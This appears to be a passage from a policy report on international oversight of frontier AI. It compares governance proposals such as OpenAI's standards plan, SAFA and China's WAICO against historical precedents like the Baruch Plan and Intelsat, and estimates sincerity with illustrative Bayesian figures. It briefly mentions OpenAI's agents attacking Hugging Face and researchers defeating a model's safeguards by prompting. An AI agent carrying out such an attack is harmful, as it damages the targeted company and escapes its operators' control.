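On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement's 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

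The statement asks developers for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and for enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

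These powers are modest. The 20 countries did not ask for the power to restrict deployment, which OpenAI had proposed in 2023, or call for slower research. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement binds nobody and leaves the thresholds undefined. If governments met only after a model had crossed a threshold, they might be discussing a system that its developer was already using.

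The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not among the first signatories. Not signing did not always mean opposition. France's foreign minister called for an international framework two days later, and British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Other countries can still sign.

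Stubb would prefer a body inside the UN modelled on the IAEA. But he told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre thought the G7 or G20 might be more focused. Moving the body out of the UN would remove one American objection, but Washington would still object to a regulator with authority over American companies. A smaller forum would also exclude many of the countries that AI could harm.

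Campaigners welcomed the statement and asked for more. Nicolas Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, said that governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial capital, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, likewise thought the situation was so urgent that only practical solutions would do. The signatories did not announce a budget or a date for negotiations.

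### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump received President Xi at the White House on 24 September, and AI was on the agenda. Xi said both countries were responsible for keeping the technology under human control. The next day the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead.

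Two countries can settle terms faster than the whole UN, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with SALT I, and the United States and China are home to nearly all the leading developers. But countries outside the talks would have no say in what counts as an incident or who is told about it. Australia would not have learned of the June break-in through a channel between the United States and China.

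### What countries without frontier developers can do

Many Europeans concluded from the events of June that Europe should build its own frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments backed to compete with Boeing. In The Decoder's collection of researchers' views, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Jonas Geiping replies that the French company Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them. Mistral was reportedly trying to raise €3 billion in June, while the plan for computing capacity that OpenAI backed in September would cost well over a hundred times as much.

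Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe cannot compete at the frontier of AI and should secure access by contract, offering investment in data centres in exchange and backing the contracts with trade threats. The threats are essential to his plan because a contract with a developer may not be enough. In June the US government forbade Anthropic to serve its foreign customers, although the company wanted to, and a contract with Anthropic would not have prevented this.

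Countries could get better terms by buying together. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of services a year to a group of countries, and the group threatens to stop buying unless the developer accepts inspections that would cost it $2 billion. A single country that buys $0.5 billion could not make refusal more expensive than acceptance, but the whole group could. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the group. If its hospitals, banks and offices gain $20 billion a year from the service beyond what they pay, they would lose more than the developer. If a substitute gave them $17 billion of that gain, they would lose only $3 billion.

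A modest amount of independent capacity is therefore worth having even if Europe never reaches the frontier. Chinese open-weight models already provide part of it. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop publishing weights, and wants Europe to have several providers of its own. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe proposed a "Buy European Tech Act" to give such providers customers, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*.

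Some countries supply parts of the chip industry that are hard to replace. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Germany, which makes their optics, signed the September statement. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control other stages of production, did not. Withholding machines would hurt new factories, but chips already in data centres would keep running, so the pressure would take months or years to build, whereas the Commerce Department needed 90 minutes. The Dutch machines also contain American components, so Washington could retaliate against their maker. So far the Netherlands has used its position mainly to refuse sales to China, at the request of the United States.

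Market rules are the most developed of these options. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on sale in Europe, test it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide sales. A developer can avoid the rules by keeping a model out of the EU, as Meta did with a new model in 2024, but that becomes more expensive as more countries adopt the same requirements. The larger gap is models that a company uses only internally, which are hard to regulate through rules about what it may sell.

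### Whom could a body without the leaders inspect?

Governments have founded weapons treaties without the countries that mattered most. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has dozens of members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it, and no warhead has come under its control. An AI body founded by the September signatories would begin in a similar position, since none of them has a developer close to the frontier. Unlike the nuclear treaty's members, the signatories could examine some of the technology without its owners' help.

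They could test Chinese open-weight models, and they could buy access to the public versions of American ones and try to defeat the safeguards. Such testing is useful. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5 by prompting the model. A shared laboratory would let Latvia or Kenya see results that neither could afford to produce alone. If the results were good, insurers and public agencies might rely on them, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

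Such a body could not see unreleased models or how companies use AI to build the next ones, so it would miss dangers that arise inside laboratories, as the Hugging Face attack did. The signatories could make inspection a condition for new data centres on their territory, but a developer could move its sensitive work elsewhere. Some host countries also need American export licences for the chips in those data centres.

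The companies might let inspectors in voluntarily. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November several of the largest joined Finland, other governments and researchers in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. A developer could turn that pledge into a contract with the new body, and after June it would have a reason to do so, because foreign customers want reassurance.

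Washington could still stop a body founded without the United States from inspecting American laboratories, even if the developer was willing and the inspectors were qualified, because the body could need permission from the Commerce Department. A Finnish inspector, for example, is a foreign national, and under the order of 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to show that inspector Mythos 5. The legal case for requiring a licence would be stronger than it was for ordinary users if the inspector could examine the model's weights, since the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology.

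## The proposals compared by the tests

The table scores the terms of seven proposals against the eight tests. It uses the Baruch Plan as Baruch presented it in June 1946, Intelsat under its 1964 agreement, the coalition of democracies as Amodei described it in 2026, and OpenAI's plan of 21 September 2026. SAFA is the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up, and WAICO is China's organisation. "Not stated" means that neither the proposal's text nor published reports make the answer clear.

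| Test | Baruch Plan | NPT | Intelsat | Coalition | OpenAI's plan | SAFA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal obligations | Partly met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Order of concessions | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not stated | Partly met | Not stated |
| Control of decisions | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
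| Inspection of the leader | Partly met | Not met | Not stated | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Freedom to refuse or leave | Not stated | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Secure share of benefits | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not stated | Not stated | Partly met |
| Decline of privilege over time | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
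| Fit between restriction and hazard | Met | Partly met | Not stated | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Not stated |

### The contested entries

The Baruch Plan gets "partly met" for inspection and for decline of privilege because the United States would eventually have handed its atomic plants to international managers and given up its bombs. No other leader in the table offered to end its privilege completely. But Baruch did not specify who would decide whether the new controls were adequate, so the United States could have postponed both steps indefinitely.

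The NPT's entry for inspection is "not met" rather than "partly met". The five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into some civilian sites, but each state chooses which sites to list, and none lists the sites where it makes weapons.

Intelsat's entries depend on the year. Under the 1973 agreements, the American governor could neither pass nor block a decision alone, and the American share fell automatically as other countries used the satellites more. Control of decisions and decline of privilege would both be "met" under those agreements. Inspection and fit are "not stated" because telephone satellites posed no danger that needed inspection or restriction.

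Anthropic admitted outside evaluators and postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The coalition still fails the test on the order of concessions, because a company made those concessions and can take them back. The United States would lead the coalition, and Amodei wants it to tighten export controls before negotiating with China.

American testers would examine American laboratories under both the coalition and SAFA, but the entries for inspection differ because the proposals have different leaders. The United States leads the coalition, and a tester it employs or licenses is not independent of it. Three companies lead SAFA, and an outside auditor could be independent of them, although SAFA would decide which auditors qualify.

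SAFA would at least evaluate its founders' models first. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA could include them once their models reached its threshold. SAFA, the founders' own body, would set that threshold, and the founders have not decided who may join. They have considered respected outsiders for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Such people could make SAFA more independent if the founders could not dismiss them. ARI, an American policy group, argues that developers have already retreated from earlier safety commitments, and that those who gain from weak oversight should not write their own rules.

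WAICO is rated "partly met" for freedom because a country loses little by refusing to join, but the published descriptions do not give the terms for leaving. The benefits to members are also mixed, since a government can keep a model it has downloaded but depends on Beijing for training places.

### Four tests that no proposal fully meets

The eight full passes in the table are all for equal obligations, freedom to refuse or leave, secure benefits, or fit between restriction and hazard. No proposal fully meets the tests on order of concessions, control of decisions, inspection of the leader, or decline of privilege. A leader can promise equal rules, or rules that fit the danger, without giving up anything it has. It does give something up when it makes the first concession, shares votes, opens its laboratories, or accepts an end date for its privileges, so a joiner would learn more from a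 pass on any of these tests.

Equal obligations and fit are the easiest tests to pass on paper. No proposal fails on fit, and only the NPT fails on equal obligations, because its text openly creates two classes of member. With neutral wording, the treaty would have passed without requiring any state to give up its weapons.

The test of freedom to refuse separates the AI proposals more clearly. Amodei's coalition is designed so that countries outside it would be worse off, while nobody has to adopt OpenAI's standards or join SAFA. The test of declining privilege separates Intelsat from the NPT because, although both began on unequal terms, only Intelsat's founding agreement required a conference to replace those terms.

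None of the four AI proposals has a published voting rule, whereas Intelsat's founders published every country's quota in 1964. Some of these omissions are understandable, because Amodei wrote essays rather than a treaty, and SAFA is still being planned. WAICO's agreement may contain a rule that the published descriptions omit. A prospective member should ask for the rule before joining, because a leader has more reason to concede votes while it still needs members.

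### Schemes that pass by asking for little

OpenAI's plan fully passes three tests, more than any other proposal, but it restricts nobody. Rules that impose no obligations treat everyone equally, and any country can refuse them, so they pass such tests easily. A country deciding whether to join can correct for this by asking what the clause behind each pass would make the leader do differently. Under OpenAI's plan, American laboratories would not have to do anything until the US government adopted the standards.

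This check removes six of the eight full passes: all three of OpenAI's, SAFA's for freedom, and Intelsat's and WAICO's for equal obligations. The remaining two belong to the Baruch Plan and Intelsat. The Baruch Plan would have taken over dangerous atomic plants, including the American ones, and left safer work to national licence-holders. Intelsat gave its members part ownership of the satellites, so Comsat could not treat the network as its own property.

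A scheme that does little now may still lead to a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* notes that American airline leaders asked for federal oversight in the 1920s, when fatal accidents were routine, and got the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the newspaper in February 2026 that AI rules could spread as aviation rules did, with other countries copying the American model. But he was describing a network of advisory institutes, whereas Altman had called hours earlier for "something like the IAEA".

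OpenAI's ambitions have also varied. In a June post that Gizmodo quotes, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The September standards include no power to slow anyone's development. A joiner that relied on the June post would wrongly expect the September plan to provide that protection.

Hassabis's July plan describes how voluntary rules would become binding. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the United States. A board with a majority of independent experts would run the reviewing body. But Hassabis set no date for the change and did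 not say who would judge whether the review worked. Baruch's promise to stop making bombs had a similar gap.

### OpenAI's plan, clause by clause

Two of the plan's clauses would place some burden on OpenAI. OpenAI writes in the same document that its first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, so a common measure of how much research AI does inside each company would expose its most important project. The severity scale would apply to OpenAI's own Hugging Face break-in, although Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks such a protocol would have helped it handle that case.

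The plan also inspires less confidence because it rules out licences and mandatory review before release, and because it gives CAISI, an American government centre, the coordinating role without a voting rule to limit it. Even a sincere company might leave out mandatory review because it expected Washington to reject it, so the omission is only moderate evidence against OpenAI.

Several passages are very weak evidence either way. OpenAI says the standards should favour no company, country or business model. Altman adds, in a post quoted in C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*, that they should let new companies and makers of open models compete. Almost anyone proposing standards would say these things. The plan's appeals to American interests are also weak evidence, because a sincere company might need them to persuade Washington.

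Bayes' rule can combine these judgements. For each feature, the table gives invented chances that a sincere proposer and a dominance-seeking one would include it. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio. A feature with a ratio above 1 should raise confidence that the proposer is sincere, and one with a ratio below 1 should lower it.

| Feature of OpenAI's plan | Sincere proposer | Dominance-seeking proposer | Ratio |
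|---|---|---|---|
| No favoured company, country or business model | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Measures of automated research inside companies | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Incident scale that covers testing | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| No licences or mandatory review | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| CAISI coordinates, with no voting rule | 60% | 90% | 0.667 |

A joiner that starts at 50% gives even odds, or 1 to 1. Multiplying by the five ratios gives

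1 × 1.125 × 1.75 × 1.4 × 0.625 × 0.667 ≈ 1.15,

which is a probability of 1.15 / 2.15, or about 53%. The costly clauses and the worrying ones nearly cancel out.

If OpenAI added an *inspection clause*, any two national institutes other than CAISI could jointly examine the most capable models of developers in participating countries, including models used only internally. Inspectors would give the same notice everywhere. If the chances of acceptance are again 80% and 20%, the invented figures from the earlier example, the ratio is 4 and confidence rises to about 82%.

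A *voting clause* could give CAISI and the ten institutes on OpenAI's list one vote each, require a two-thirds majority for every decision, and pass the coordinating role to an elected institute after three years. A decision would need eight of the eleven votes, so CAISI could block one only with three other institutes. Suppose 60% of sincere proposers and 30% of the rest would accept this clause. The ratio of 2 would replace the 0.667 for having no voting rule, and confidence would rise to about 78% with the voting clause alone and 93% with both clauses. The 93% is too high because it treats the two clauses as independent evidence, when a proposer that accepts one is more likely to accept the other.

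With the two clauses, the plan would also meet the tests for inspection of the leader, control of decisions, and decline of privilege. Its existing pass on equal obligations would mean more, because American laboratories would have to open on the same terms as others. The plan would still not settle who makes the first concession or what a country such as Kenya would gain.

Who should vote is a separate choice. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three memberships: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, mostly rich democracies; the United States and China, possibly with the other signatories; and all countries. OpenAI's list is closest to the Seoul group. Adding China would make twelve votes, and eight would still be enough to pass a standard, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

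OpenAI could write both clauses, but it could not make the American government accept them. A company that expected Washington to refuse could add them to look generous, without expecting to carry them out. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of insincere ones would add the inspection clause, its inclusion would raise confidence in OpenAI's sincerity only to about 60%. OpenAI could give stronger evidence by signing contracts with foreign institutes and asking the Commerce Department for any export licences the inspectors needed.

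### What a good score cannot guarantee

The calculation treats a proposer as either sincere or bent on dominance, but most leaders probably want both safety and an advantage. A joiner needs to know which aim will prevail when the two conflict, and they may not conflict until after the founding text is written. If SAFA's testers found a dangerous flaw in a founder's model the week before its launch, the founder's response would show which aim prevails more clearly than any clause about intentions.

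Officials can also administer a well-written rule badly. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, after the US government limited access to Fable 5 and then GPT-5.6 in June 2026, nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission for a general release, apparently not even the administration. A rule whose wording matches the danger can become arbitrary if each company has to guess what will satisfy the official in charge.

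A willing agency may lack staff. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. If CAISI could run ten full tests a year and thirty models qualified, twenty would go untested, and a country that had joined might never learn how officials chose which to test. A national scheme can also displace state regulators. As the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, OpenAI's June blueprint would turn several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states' own rules, so California could not easily step in if the federal agency did its job poorly.

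Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. Independence would protect companies from political orders, but an auditor that depends on three large laboratories for its income has reason to be lenient. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined, so even an honest auditor's report might have no consequences.

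Leaders also change, and new ones can reverse earlier policy, as the Trump administration did when it revoked AI safeguards it inherited from President Biden. If each new president had a one in five chance of abandoning an oversight body, the body would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving three changes of president. A ratified treaty would improve those odds. Joiners can also protect themselves by taking benefits early, such as training for their own inspectors.

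The most serious limit of the scores is that they don't change when a leader pulls far ahead. A leader has a selfish reason to keep a promise only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Today, breaking a promise might gain the United States 3 units and lose it 5, because it depends on foreign suppliers and customers. If recursive self-improvement later raised the gain from dominance to 20 and reduced the loss to 1, the same promise would no longer restrain it, though the treaty's text and score would be the same. Joiners should therefore give more weight to clauses that take effect while the leader still depends on its partners, such as an inspection next spring, than to later benefits, such as a larger share of votes in 2035.

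A leader could also honour an inspection clause and still hide a training run that nobody knew to ask about because, as SiliconANGLE points out, outsiders see very little of what happens inside data centres.

### Unequal terms as the price of agreement

Prospective members that insist a proposal pass every test may end up with no agreement at all. In 1968 none of the nuclear-weapon states would have disarmed in order to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2026 the American government rejected a global regulator outright. If a catastrophe is likely enough, accepting a flawed inspectorate that the American government supports could save more lives than holding out for a fairer one.

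Suppose the risk of catastrophe over a decade is 10% without an agreement, 5% under an unequal agreement that the leader would certainly accept, and 3% under an equal one that it would accept with probability *p*. If refusal ends the talks, insisting on equality leaves a risk of

3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 7*p* per cent.

Insisting would bring the risk below 5% only if *p*, the chance of acceptance, is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. With a 30% chance of acceptance, insisting would leave the risk at 7.9%, so the unequal agreement would be much safer.

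This comparison treats domination as harmless. If joiners consider living under the leader's rules as bad as an extra 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk, the unequal agreement is equivalent to a 7% risk, and insisting becomes worthwhile once *p* passes 3/7, or about 43%. Joiners who fear domination more should accept a greater chance of failure. The objection is still strong, because even 43% looks optimistic for an agreement giving foreign inspectors access to American laboratories in 2026.

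But talks can continue after a refusal, and those who join can ask for limits on inequality without demanding full equality. For example, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the AI companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help write them and the standards are enforceable.

For example, an exception could cover only the leader's model weights and end either on a fixed date or once the other members certify that their institutes can hold the weights securely.

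A time limit may cost the leader less than it seems. If it values each year's privilege 10% less than the previous year's, the first ten years are worth

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of a permanent privilege. It could accept an end date and keep most of what it wanted. This works for a leader that expects rivals to catch up, as the United States did when it founded Intelsat. A leader that expects recursive self-improvement may care most about the years after the tenth, when its lead could be largest. It would resist an end date much harder, and joiners would have correspondingly more reason to insist on one.
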